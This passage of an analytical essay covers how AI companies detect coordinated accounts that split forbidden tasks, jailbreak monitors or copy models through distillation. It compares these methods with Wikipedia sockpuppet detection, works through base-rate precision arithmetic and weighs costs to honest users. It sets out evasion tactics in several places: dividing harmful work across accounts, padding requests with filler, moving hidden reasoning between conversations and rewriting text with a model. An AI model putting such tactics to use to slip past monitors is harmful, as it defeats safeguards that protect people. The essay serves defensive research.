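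Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues reply that rotating accounts costs money, since each new account may need its own payment method or identity check, and that opening and switching accounts can leave traces a company could detect. They also cite an espionage campaign in which Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved, though Anthropic did not specify how the attackers had divided the work among the accounts. The reply is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Isak and Dressman leave the problem to future work and suggest that payment methods, devices and IP addresses may be harder to spread than user IDs.

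### Tests that spread requests over many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated an operator with many accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A weaker model directed several GPT-5.2 agents through difficult cybersecurity exercises, presenting each agent's part as ordinary engineering work. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that checked each conversation separately caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly all attacks whose steps took place in one conversation.

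Their own monitor gives every request a suspicion score and an embedding, then adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all accounts. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. The monitor detects groups by content, so it doesn't require information about who owns the accounts.

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With 10 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, a monitor would interrupt about 400 innocent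 conversations in a stream of 27,200 innocent and 272 harmful ones.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor under 1,159 user IDs. They knew how it worked and could look up its scores. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different IDs. Wiki-PR had made a similar mistake on Wikipedia by citing the same websites for different customers.

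*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no account data. It trained an embedding to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together, even when they concern different subjects, and used harmless requests only as examples to push away. TwinGate blocks a new request if its embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request. It also uses a second, untrained embedding to detect near-copies of earlier requests, and repeats the earlier decision for them so that a popular harmless question isn't blocked. On goals not in the training data, TwinGate interrupted over 76% of attacks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

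Harmful requests from the same task are much harder to link when innocent requests resemble them. Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to take one part of a task and find the other parts among 50,000 WildChat requests. Its first result was correct 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 77.2% when they added five similar requests from other tasks for each search.

### Identical requests with different purposes

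Sun, Zhao and colleagues, who include two of TwinGate's developers, tested an extreme case of this difficulty. They split 91 forbidden programming tasks into 365 pieces and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

None of the eight practical defences tested stopped many attacks within these limits. The best let 97.6% of attacks succeed, and TwinGate blocked none. Most of the detectors were good at recognising what a request asked for, but they couldn't tell whether somebody would combine the answer with other answers.

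In the first section's example, accounts X, Y and Z divide a forbidden job between them. If three strangers happened to send the same three requests, the company's records would be identical, so any program that relied on those records would produce the same output.

The researchers also calculated the best result that any defence could achieve if it couldn't tell the attackers' requests from harmless requests for the same pieces:

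attack success = 1 − B/D

Attack success on the least protected task, when attackers get only one attempt at each piece, can't fall below 1 − B/D. B is the number of harmless requests the defence blocks. Each task has a piece with the fewest harmless requests, and D is the total of those requests over all tasks. Blocking all of them would stop every attack. In this dataset, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. The defence may block at most 1% of harmless requests, or about 114, so attack success can't fall below about 94%.

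Account records can change this result. If the harmless requests for a piece come from an established account and the attackers' requests come from new ones, a defence can block the new accounts. In the researchers' calculation, blocking them stopped every attack and only about 0.8% of the harmless requests. The advantage shrank quickly when attackers could try again after a refusal.

This test is deliberately hard, with about 31 harmless requests for each piece. On a real service, people may rarely request some of the pieces innocently, and a defence could then block those pieces while refusing few harmless requests. A company could use its own logs to estimate how often people request each piece innocently.

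### Detecting queries that copy a model

Researchers were trying to detect model copying before today's chatbots existed. PRADA, a 2018 detector, measured the distances between successive queries and raised an alarm when those distances differed from the ones in harmless traffic.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) adapts the idea to language models. The detector turns a batch of requests into embeddings and compares their distribution with that of past harmless requests, so it can flag a batch even if no single request looks suspicious. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

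When a campaign uses many accounts, each one may supply too few requests to analyse. Analysing the accounts as a group requires somebody to have found the group first. Analysing all of the service's traffic can miss the campaign among the other requests. For example, a campaign that supplies 1,000 of a million requests moves the average embedding only a thousandth of the way from the average of the other requests towards its own.

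*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines whether a company could use requests alone to detect accounts that are jointly copying its model, after their operator has removed clues such as shared payment details. It concludes that such monitoring is worthwhile but would not stop all copying. The monitor detects coordinated changes of topic, so a customer who tests a model's abilities from ten accounts looks like someone copying it.

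A newer paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), concentrates on whatever distributes the requests. It cites Facebook's CopyCatch and SynchroTrap.

### The missing benchmark

No public dataset from an AI service seems to show which accounts share an operator. Sun, Zhao and colleagues confirm that public collections of requests lack reliable links between accounts, so they had to invent the account groups in their own test. TwinGate's developers say they are releasing their 3.62 million requests, but these have no account data. Researchers can therefore test whether a program recognises parts of the same task, but not whether it could link an operator's accounts by combining habits, timing and payment records.

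The two-month exercise by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues suggests how to build such a dataset, since it produced 1,159 user IDs belonging to six known people. A larger version could recruit a few hundred participants, give each several accounts and a mix of harmless and forbidden tasks, and record who used which account. It wouldn't show how professional operators behave, but it would let researchers measure account linking on requests to an AI model.

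## What rarity and sparse logs do to the Wikipedia results

Outsiders can't test the Wikipedia methods directly on an AI service because there is no public dataset of linked accounts. But they can match each Wikipedia input to its nearest counterpart on the service, then apply the error rates measured on Wikipedia to millions of customers. In that calculation, methods that judge one account or one pair at a time do poorly. Adding up the evidence from a whole group works much better, as long as the accounts don't resemble one another for an innocent reason.

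### Matching the inputs

Most inputs to the Wikipedia classifiers have some counterpart in an AI company's logs, though often a poor one.

| Wikipedia input | Nearest record on an AI service | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Page edited | Topic or prompt template | A program has to infer it, and many innocent customers share it |
| Page categories | Similarity between embeddings of requests | Nobody has sorted the topics by hand |
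| Edit comment | Wording of the request | Usually longer, but a script may have written it |
| Reversal of an edit | Refusal or safety flag | Harmless-looking parts of a task don't trigger it |
| Time between edits | Time between requests | Often depends on software rather than a person |
| Second edit to the same page | Follow-up or reworded request | Normal in any conversation |
| Edit to a discussion page | None | |

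Timing features would need a lot of rework. In their study of the VEWS vandalism detector, Kumar and colleagues sorted the gaps between edits using limits of three and 15 minutes. They found that vandals made 35% of their edits within 15 minutes of the previous one, compared with 30% for benign users. In a chat with an AI model, most follow-up messages probably arrive within 15 minutes, and a program that calls the model automatically may send several requests a second. Each kind of customer would need different limits.

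Wikipedia's reverts have a better counterpart in AI services than they did a year ago. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and it includes a one-sentence explanation. This resembles a revert with its explanatory note, except that the model is assessing its own conversation and no other customer can see or dispute the verdict.

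An account's behavior after a refusal may be more useful than the refusal. In the VEWS data, when a vandal edited the same page again, somebody had undone the vandal's previous edit there in 34% of cases, compared with 5% for benign users. The equivalent on an AI service is a user who keeps rewording a refused request. A company could easily count such sequences, but a nurse whose question about overdoses is mistakenly refused will also reword it.

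An AI company can't rely on the public to notice coordinated accounts, because only its own staff and software see the requests to its model. On Wikipedia, a ring has to change articles in public, where any reader can notice an odd edit. The AI company also has no shared page on which to compare accounts, and often no long history of their activity. Wikipedia normally keeps edits for good, while AI companies generally delete requests after a set period, and some business customers arrange for the company not to store them at all. Investigators may never see the whole of a campaign that lasts several months.

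However, the company has device, network and payment data. Even Wikipedia's checkusers have no payment data, since editing Wikipedia is free. If 40 accounts pay with the same card, that is usually stronger evidence of coordination than any similarity between their requests. None of the Wikipedia experiments had comparable evidence.

### One account at a time

The multi-source LSTM's false positive rate of about 15% follows from the recall (96.67%), precision (88.35%) and accuracy (91.33%) that Yuan and colleagues published for the standard threshold.

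For every 100 vandals in the test, the program missed 3.33 and raised 96.67 × 11.65 / 88.35 ≈ 12.75 false alarms, for a total of 16.08 errors. Since 8.67% of its answers were wrong, vandals must have made up 8.67 / 16.08 ≈ 53.9% of the 10,418 test users, or about 5,620. The other 4,800 were benign, and the program wrongly flagged about 716 of them, a false positive rate of 716 / 4,800 ≈ 14.9%.

Now suppose that an AI service has 10 million accounts, a round number chosen for illustration, and that 20,000 of them are coordinated. That is about the size of the largest proxy network Anthropic has described. If the LSTM kept its Wikipedia error rates, the result would be:

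coordinated accounts flagged = 0.9667 × 20,000 ≈ 19,300

innocent accounts flagged = 0.149 × 9,980,000 ≈ 1,490,000

precision = 19,300 / (19,300 + 1,490,000) ≈ 1.3%

An investigator who spent five minutes on each flagged account would need about 125,000 hours to check them all. The classifier is as good as it was on Wikipedia, but only one account in 500 is coordinated here, whereas more than half of the users in the Wikipedia test were vandals.

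Raising the threshold hardly helps. The table shows results for the LSTM at two thresholds, then for two hypothetical classifiers with the same recall as the LSTM at a threshold of 0.5 but far fewer false alarms.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, threshold 0.5 | 96.7% | 14.9% | 1,490,000 | 1.3% |
| LSTM, threshold 0.9 | 74.1% | 6.4% | 638,000 | 2.3% |
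| Imaginary | 96.7% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 66% |
| Imaginary | 96.7% | 0.02% | about 2,000 | about 90% |

To reach 90% precision, a program can flag at most one innocent account for every nine coordinated ones, or about 2,150 innocent accounts in all. That is about 0.02% of the 9,980,000 innocent accounts, a false positive rate roughly 700 times lower than the LSTM's.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in a test of detectors for hijacked AI agents. One detector had an AUROC of 87.9%, but when 2% of the cases were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. With attacks at 0.1%, the calculated precision was 0.4%. Precision also varied with the choice of innocent cases. With attacks at 2%, it was 11.7% if all the innocent cases were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard. An AI company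 that tested a detector on randomly chosen customers could therefore get many more false alerts than it expected from a large group of unusual ones.

Anthropic's published error rates look much closer to what is needed, but they are measured per request, and a rate that is excellent for requests can be useless for accounts. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the company's filter against the extraction of hidden reasoning wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If the company flagged every account with at least one blocked request, and each innocent request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, a customer who sent 670 legitimate requests would have a 1 − 0.999⁶⁷⁰ ≈ 49% chance of being falsely flagged. The true share of such customers falsely flagged would be lower, because 0.1% is an upper limit and mistakes probably concentrate on a few customers with unusual work.

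The self-assessments described above apply to whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 500 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 1,560 correct flags and 9,980 false ones, a precision of 13.5%. That is tolerable for a first check, especially as the method finds 94% of the high-priority cases and ranks its flags for reviewers. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. But these figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can be wrong too.

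Researchers know that their samples are unrealistic. Raszewski and De Kock call the true ratio of genuine users to sockpuppets too extreme to reproduce or learn from, so they aimed for two innocent edits per sockpuppet edit, a ratio they describe as arbitrary. An unrealistic ratio does little harm if they also publish the recall and the false positive rate, because readers can then calculate precision for any base rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter for harmful text, calculates precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false positive rate, because a sample too small to contain a false positive would otherwise make the filter's precision look perfect.

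That precaution matters a great deal at 0.02%. If a program makes no errors on n innocent accounts, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. A company would need to test about 14,000 innocent accounts with no false alarms to be confident of 90% precision in the example above. Yuan and colleagues tested about 4,800 benign users, so even a perfect score would not have justified that confidence.

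The LSTM could still be useful as a first step, because it would clear 85% of the innocent accounts and miss only 3% of the coordinated ones. The odds that a random account is coordinated are 20,000 to 9,980,000, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.967 / 0.149 ≈ 6.5. If five independent tests of this quality all flagged an account, the odds would rise to about 23 to 1, or a precision of 96%, and all five would flag 84% of the coordinated accounts. Finding five tests that don't all make the same mistakes would be hard.

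### Fifty trillion pairs

Flagging accounts one at a time avoids comparing them with each other, an advantage Raszewski and De Kock mention when they discuss methods based on activity data. Account linking compares pairs, and 10 million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs (10,000,000 × 9,999,999 / 2). A program that wrongly linked one innocent pair in a million, far better than any result in the Wikipedia experiments, would create about 50 million false links.

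How much the 50 million false links reduce precision depends on how the 20,000 coordinated accounts are organised. If one operator runs them all, they form about 200 million true pairs, and a program that found all of them would have a precision of 80%. If they instead belong to 2,000 rings of ten accounts, there are only 90,000 true pairs (2,000 × 45), and precision falls to 0.2%. Known sockpuppet groups on Wikipedia averaged about nine accounts, so a method that linked the accounts in a huge proxy network might be useless against rings of the size Wikipedia usually deals with.

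Other fields that search for very rare items have the same problem. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses a program that looks for 10,000 documents in a rare language among 100 billion on the web. The program finds 9,900 of them, but its false positive rate of 0.01% adds 10 million documents in other languages.

False links do more damage when a program treats all connected accounts as one group, as Facebook's SynchroTrap did. Fifty million false links among 10 million accounts give each account an average of ten. If those links were spread randomly, nearly every customer would end up in one group. Random links start to form a giant cluster once accounts average more than one link each, so the error rate would have to stay below about one pair in ten million just to prevent this.

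The usual remedy is candidate filtering, which means choosing a small set of plausible pairs before comparing any in detail. A program groups the accounts by a fairly rare value, such as a payment card, a device identifier or an unusual prompt template, and compares only accounts in the same group. If this divides the 10 million accounts into 200,000 groups of 50, each group contains 1,225 pairs. The total is 245 million pairs, about 200,000 times fewer than before. An embedding shortlist also reduces the number of pairs, leaving at most a billion with 100 candidates per account.

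The shared value has to be rare. If 100,000 customers use the same VPN server, that one address produces 5 billion pairs of customers, about 20 times as many as all the groups of 50 together. Programs therefore ignore very common values or require a second match.

Filtering saves a lot of computing, but it reduces false links by less than the drop in the number of pairs suggests, because the innocent pairs that remain already look alike. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) measured this for programs that decide from company names whether two firms belong to the same corporate family. One standard method made no false matches among random pairs, but it wrongly matched 3.2% of pairs that had passed a filter and 4.6% of those that shared a distinctive word. According to the paper, a test on random pairs alone would give "a precision no practitioner will observe".

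The 3.2% rate comes from company names and may not hold for accounts. If it did, the 245 million filtered pairs would produce about 7.8 million false links, compared with 50 million for the unfiltered program that erred once in a million pairs. If the program used only one filter, no false link could reach outside its group of 50, so innocent accounts could not form one giant cluster, but combining several filters would remove that protection.

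A filter also limits recall, since the program never compares two accounts that the filter doesn't pair. A filter based on shared pages alone would have left out at least one account in 40% of the sockpuppet groups that Wikimedia examined. Using several filters and comparing any pair that passes at least one of them recovers many of these accounts. If one filter misses 30% of true pairs and another misses 40%, the two together miss 12%, provided that their misses are independent. An operator who uses a different payment card for each account probably uses different devices too, so the real figure would be higher.

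### Are AI records really sparser?

The published figures don't show that AI companies generally have less data on each account than Wikipedia has, even though an operator can spread requests over thousands of accounts.

| Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia vandals, all pages | 9.4 edits |
| Benign users in the same dataset | 36.8 edits |
| Wikipedia vandals with at least two article edits | about 3.5 article edits before the block |
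| Anthropic's three distillation campaigns | about 670 exchanges |
| OpenAI's July campaign at its peak | about 4 matching requests in two days |

The first two averages come from the VEWS data, in which 17,027 vandals made 160,651 edits and 16,549 benign users made 609,389. An average account in Anthropic's campaigns left about 70 times as many records as an average vandal. Without Moonshot's few but very active accounts, the campaign average falls to about 560 records per account.

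OpenAI's campaign had only four events. That is too few for many behavioural features and for the model by Raszewski and De Kock, who required at least ten edits from the main account. Kumar and colleagues found that vandals and benign users returned to the same pages at almost the same rate over their first four edits. The groups did differ in how often they edited discussion pages and other non-article pages, but that measure has no counterpart on an AI service.

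But the four requests are only those that matched the extraction pattern. The accounts may have sent others, which OpenAI would have in its logs. Requests are also longer than edit comments. Four chats of the median length that Pham and colleagues found would contain about twice as much text as nine average comments in the Wikipedia sockpuppet data.

The operators' method may also have left more direct evidence. Johnson explains that they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out. If the two conversations belonged to different accounts, the copied data would link those accounts without any need to compare their habits. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI could trace the data this way.

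Fast enforcement also shortens the records. 许 reports that Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. This limits how much an operator can collect, but leaves investigators with less than two hours of the attack to compare with any replacement accounts.

### Adding up the evidence from a group

Even when sparse logs give only weak evidence about each account, the combined evidence about a group can be strong. Suppose an investigator has a list of 20 accounts and, before looking at their requests, puts the odds that they are coordinated at one to a million. The investigator then finds that each account behaves in a way that is twice as common in coordinated groups as among innocent customers. Each account doubles the odds, so 20 accounts multiply them by 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which makes them slightly better than even. With 27 accounts, the odds would be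 about 134 to 1 in favor of coordination.

A single account in this example isn't enough reason to act, since it only raises the odds from one in a million to two in a million. If each account multiplied the odds by ten, six accounts would bring them to even. If each multiplied them by only 1.1, it would take 145. Weak evidence can add up across accounts, which is the best argument for group detection on an AI service, where one operator may have thousands of accounts that have each done very little.

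The investigator must choose the group before looking at this evidence. Suppose the behaviour is using the company's newest model, which all coordinated accounts do and half of innocent ones do, or about five million customers. A program free to pick any 20 of those innocent customers could assemble a vast number of supposed rings, each with even odds of being real by the calculation above. The investigator should choose the group using something else, such as a shared payment card, and then use the requests to test it.

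The evidence from each account must also be independent. Doubling the odds 20 times, once per account, is correct only if innocent accounts would each behave this way for a separate reason. If they share one reason, the first account's behaviour makes the others' behaviour predictable, and the later doublings count the same evidence again.

### When innocent accounts share a cause

Suppose a teacher gives 30 students an assignment with a prompt to paste into a chatbot. Their requests are nearly identical and arrive within the same hour, probably from the same school network. The teacher's handout explains all 30 requests, so they amount to one piece of evidence, which doubles the odds that the class is a ring from one to a million to two to a million. Counting each request as separate evidence would double the odds 30 times, to about 1,070 to 1.

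Most cases lie between these extremes, because accounts may resemble one another partly by chance and partly for a common reason. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much the overlap costs:

effective number of accounts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of accounts and ρ is the average correlation between their evidence when the accounts are innocent. Zero means the evidence is fully independent, and one means it all repeats the same fact. With 20 accounts and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 20 / 2.9 ≈ 6.9. About seven doublings raise odds of one to a million to about one to 8,400, which is still far too low to justify banning anyone.

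More accounts of the same kind would not solve this. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is ten in this example, and ten doublings raise the odds only to about one in a thousand. A program that found 5,000 such accounts would be hardly more certain than one that found 100. The program would need evidence that the innocent explanation doesn't affect, such as payment data.

Customers of one app are an even harder case than the school class. An app for summarising legal contracts might work through each customer's own account with the AI company. The app adds the same instructions to every request, so 5,000 law firms appear to use one prompt template. Their requests also carry matching technical data because the same software sends them all. When the developer switches the app to a newer model, all 5,000 accounts may change models within the same hour. A sudden switch under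 one template would be strong evidence of coordination in a distillation campaign, but here it only shows that the app was updated. The best sign of innocence may be that the firms pay with thousands of unrelated cards and ask about unrelated contracts.

Even behaviour that seems specific to extraction can be innocent. To stop operators from moving hidden reasoning between conversations, OpenAI's newest models discard later reasoning if somebody has changed an earlier part of the conversation. 日本時事新聞 reports that developers make such changes for ordinary reasons, for instance to replace old messages with a summary or shorten a tool's output. A detector that treated every altered conversation as attempted extraction would flag these developers, and might also mistake them for a coordinated group because they often use the same software libraries.

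An AI company could check for this by scoring groups it knows are innocent, such as verified schools and the customers of registered apps, as if each were a suspected ring. It would then set its threshold above nearly all of those scores. In the LSTM study of Wikipedia, 144 benign users fell into 68 groups whose members had identical embeddings and included no vandals, so treating an exact match as proof would have wrongly flagged all 144.

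## How operators adapt and which signals survive

The calculations so far assume that operators keep behaving as they did when they were measured. But operators learn from every ban that something gave the accounts away, and they will probably change whatever is easiest to change. A company therefore needs to know how hard each signal is to fake, as well as how well it works today.

### Signs that operators react

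Wikipedia's investigation reports are public, so an operator can read which habits to avoid next time. Some operators still keep habits that would be easy to change. Solorio and colleagues found the same missing space after full stops on two accounts that investigators had linked.

AI companies reveal much less about their evidence, but an operator with thousands of accounts can still see which ones survive. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), persistent operators continuously test the company's safeguards and try to evade detection. Resellers replace banned accounts and mix requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. After a new Claude model launched, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax wasn't responding to a ban, but the switch shows how quickly a large campaign can change. Anthropic reports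 that Moonshot took a more targeted approach in a later phase of its campaign and tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

Operators also watch for countermeasures. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to find out whether a provider has interfered with them. This weakens the agencies' own advice to alter answers subtly, because an operator who notices the change learns which accounts are under suspicion.

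Anthropic at first stopped only new API accounts (the kind that programs use) from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common technique for extracting a model's reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies the restriction to every API account. A rule that covers only new accounts makes old ones more valuable on the black market, which may be one reason for the extension.

### What each signal costs to change

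The table ranks the main signals from cheapest to most expensive. The order is a judgement, because nobody seems to have published the prices operators pay.

| Signal | What a change costs the operator | Innocent customers who share the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and prompt templates | Almost nothing | Users of the same app |
| Choice of model | Very little | Anyone trying a new release |
| Timing and volume | Throughput | Businesses with automated requests |
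| Devices, payment cards and identities | Money, and the trouble of finding more of them | Families, schools and small firms |
| Goal of the campaign | Much of the campaign's value | Anyone who wants the same kind of help |

An operator who slows each account's traffic needs more accounts or more time. MiniMax's campaign involved about 13 million exchanges. If each account sent 500 requests a day, about 870 accounts could complete them in 30 days. At a less conspicuous 50 requests a day, the operator would need about 8,700 accounts to finish in the same time, and would have to pay for all of them.

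An operator's goal is the hardest thing to change. An operator who wants a model's hidden reasoning can settle for the summaries that users see, but a model trained on them will perform worse. 许 reports a test in which Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the model trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

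A signal can last without distinguishing misuse from honest use. MiniMax wanted help with programming, as many honest customers do. A rare prompt template may identify a campaign almost perfectly but soon disappear. A company that finds one should quickly use it to identify the campaign's accounts, then record their payment and device details, which may still help after the operator rewrites the prompts.

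### Disguised and rewritten text

Yamak and colleagues thought that operators could change their writing style more easily than their behaviour, and language models have made changing style even easier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some operations OpenAI had caught asked its model to remove em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

Removing the dashes may fool readers on another platform, but an operator who uses the same service to do it leaves extra evidence there, because OpenAI could see both the original text and the request to change it. This evidence is weak, since many students presumably make the same request, and an operator could avoid leaving it by using a model on a private computer.

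Rewriting text with an AI model should weaken methods that depend on personal writing habits the most. Raszewski and De Kock's AUROC of 79%, for example, may not hold for an operator who has a model rewrite every comment. Rewriting could also create false links between accounts, because unrelated people who polish their requests with the same model probably end up with more similar styles.

Methods that compare the content of requests should be harder to evade, because an operator who rewords a request still has to ask for the same thing. The monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, for instance, still caught jailbreaks that its testers reused in different variants. This supports ranking wording as the easiest signal to change, although the exercise did not separately measure the effect of AI rewriting.

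Researchers could test this directly by having a language model rewrite some of the comments in the Wikipedia sockpuppet data and measuring how far the AUROC falls. They would have to rewrite innocent editors' comments too, since a classifier could otherwise score well just by recognising rewritten text.

### Why classifiers decay

A classifier trained on caught operators can get worse even if no operator changes anything, because each round of bans removes the easy cases. Suppose a service has 80 careless rings of accounts and 20 careful ones, and each month the classifier finds 90% of the careless rings and 10% of the careful ones. In the first month it finds 72 + 2 = 74 of the 100. If the company bans those and none returns, 8 careless and 18 careful rings remain. The next month the classifier finds about 7 + 2 = 9 of the 26, so its recall falls from 74% to 35%.

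Operators who do return may have changed the behaviour that exposed them, which reduces recall further. Innocent users' behaviour also changes. Mielinytė and Ross's classifier wrongly flagged far more genuine editors when they tested it on data from a later period, and adaptation by sockpuppets can't explain those errors. The behaviour of an AI service's customers may change even faster, since a new model or programming tool can alter how thousands of them work within a week.

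Mielinytė and Ross's neural language model did much better, so decay seems to depend heavily on the method. No AI company appears to have published a comparable test.

A company could measure the decay by splitting its confirmed cases by both date and operator. The recall figures below are invented, with the false positive rate held fixed.

| | Same months as the training data | Later months |
|---|---|---|
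| Other accounts of operators in the training data | 90% | 75% |
| New operators | 70% | 50% |

Here the classifier loses 15 percentage points on familiar operators as time passes and 20 points on new operators from the same months. Only the 50% figure estimates how well it would do against new operators in the future. A random split of accounts would produce a figure close to 90%, because it puts accounts from the same operators and the same months in both the training and test sets.

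The company should repeat the test after every large wave of bans, when operators have the most reason to change. It needs to wait before trusting the result, because investigators take time to confirm new cases. An abusive account opened last week may still be labeled innocent in the data, so a classifier that correctly flags it will appear to be wrong.

A company could also use old cases to check whether an update to its account-linking program had broken something that used to work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI advises other developers to keep a record of successful attacks and try them again whenever they update their safeguards. The company could replay past campaigns through its program in the same way. This would not show whether the program could find an operator who had changed tactics. To test that, the company could pay testers to run their own accounts and try to avoid detection.

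### The price of an exchange

Even imperfect detection can make a campaign too expensive. Suppose an account costs $5 and the operator pays nothing else. The accounts in the three campaigns Anthropic reported averaged about 667 exchanges each, so an exchange would cost 0.75 cents. If Anthropic stopped each account after 50 exchanges, an exchange would cost 10 cents.

| Exchanges per account | Cost per exchange | Accounts for 16 million exchanges | Total cost |
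|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | 0.75 cents | 24,000 | $120,000 |
| 50 | 10 cents | 320,000 | $1.6 million |

This would probably deter a small reseller. One that charged its customers 3 cents per exchange would go from a profit of 2.25 cents to a loss of 7 cents. A large AI developer might pay. An extra $1.6 million would be substantial but not impossible on a budget the size of DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost, $5.6 million. The US agencies consider that figure misleading because it omits the cost of the copied data.

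The number of accounts may be a bigger obstacle than the money. If one payment card could cover at most three accounts, the operator would need about 107,000 cards instead of 8,000. Finding that many cards also takes time, and a copy of an AI model loses value when the original model's developer releases a better one. 新智元 similarly describes OpenAI's aim as leaving distillers with less data, at a higher cost and a slower pace.

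Early bans raise an operator's costs by a smaller factor when the operator also pays usage fees. With a fee of 2 cents per exchange, the total cost per exchange rises from 2.75 to 12 cents, a little over four times as much rather than 13 times. Anthropic has also tried to make failed attempts expensive. According to 许, since 24 September 2026 it has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits.

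None of this does much against someone who needs only a few answers. In one experiment by Brown and colleagues, the attackers could send the stronger model at most 12 requests per forbidden question. An account that lasted 50 exchanges could finish four such questions, at $1.25 each. Hiding requests among harmless filler is also cheap on a small scale. At 0.75 cents per exchange, hiding each useful request among 999 others raises its cost to $7.50. A distillation campaign of 16 million useful exchanges would then cost $120 million, but 12 requests would cost only $90. Raising costs therefore helps defend against bulk copying, but a company needs other methods for split tasks.

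Detection also costs the defender money, since distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing their traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. It warns that operators can switch to a less protected model if other developers don't build similar defences.

### What the countermeasures do to honest users

Companies can concentrate on the signals that are expensive for operators to change. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* that around 2 November OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. The limit makes operators find more cards and machines, but it could also shut out a large family with one computer.

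Six days later, many users complained on social media that OpenAI had banned them. 机器之心 found that the complaints came mostly from people who had shared accounts or resold access, but also from students and customers in countries with lower subscription prices. Some said they had only used the service themselves. OpenAI had not commented, so the connection with the new limits was speculation.

Identity checks burden every applicant, including those who can't easily produce the right documents. An operator may be able to pay other people to lend their names, in which case the checks would add an expense without keeping the operator out. Concentrating the checks on the types of account that operators exploit most, as Anthropic has done, limits the inconvenience but encourages operators to look for another type. OpenAI now requires resellers to get approval, which gives the company a known business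 to hold responsible, but small, honest resellers may have to wait for a decision.

Changes to the software affect customers who were never under suspicion. 日本時事新聞 reports that when OpenAI's newest models discard reasoning because a developer has altered the conversation, the developer's costs can rise and the answers can be slower and sometimes worse.

Sharing indicators such as card or device details helps companies detect an operator who spreads accounts across several of them. If the operator uses one card to pay for two accounts at each of five companies, each company sees only two accounts, which is unremarkable, but together they could see all ten. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI shares clues about operators' methods with other AI companies. OpenAI also recommends that partners agree on common standards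 for bans.

When companies share warnings, one company's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose company A wrongly flags a card and company B bans the card's owner because of that warning. If A then treats B's ban as confirmation, it has counted its own error twice. Each company would need to record whether a warning came from its own evidence or another company's, and to send the others a correction when a customer wins an appeal.

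Secrecy makes such appeals difficult. Many of the users who complained in November said they hadn't received an email about the ban, and 机器之心 notes that the appeal link is in that email. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works), then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. That case shows that an appeal can correct a mistake when the customer knows the accusation, though it did not concern coordinated accounts.

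On Wikipedia, an accused editor can usually read the behavioural evidence and answer it, but showing the evidence also teaches real operators what to avoid. An AI company could decide which signals to disclose based on how hard they are to change. If it told a customer about a suspicious prompt template, an operator could replace the template the same afternoon. Telling the customer that their account shares a payment card with 40 banned accounts would help an operator much less, since new cards cost money, and an innocent customer could explain who else uses the card.
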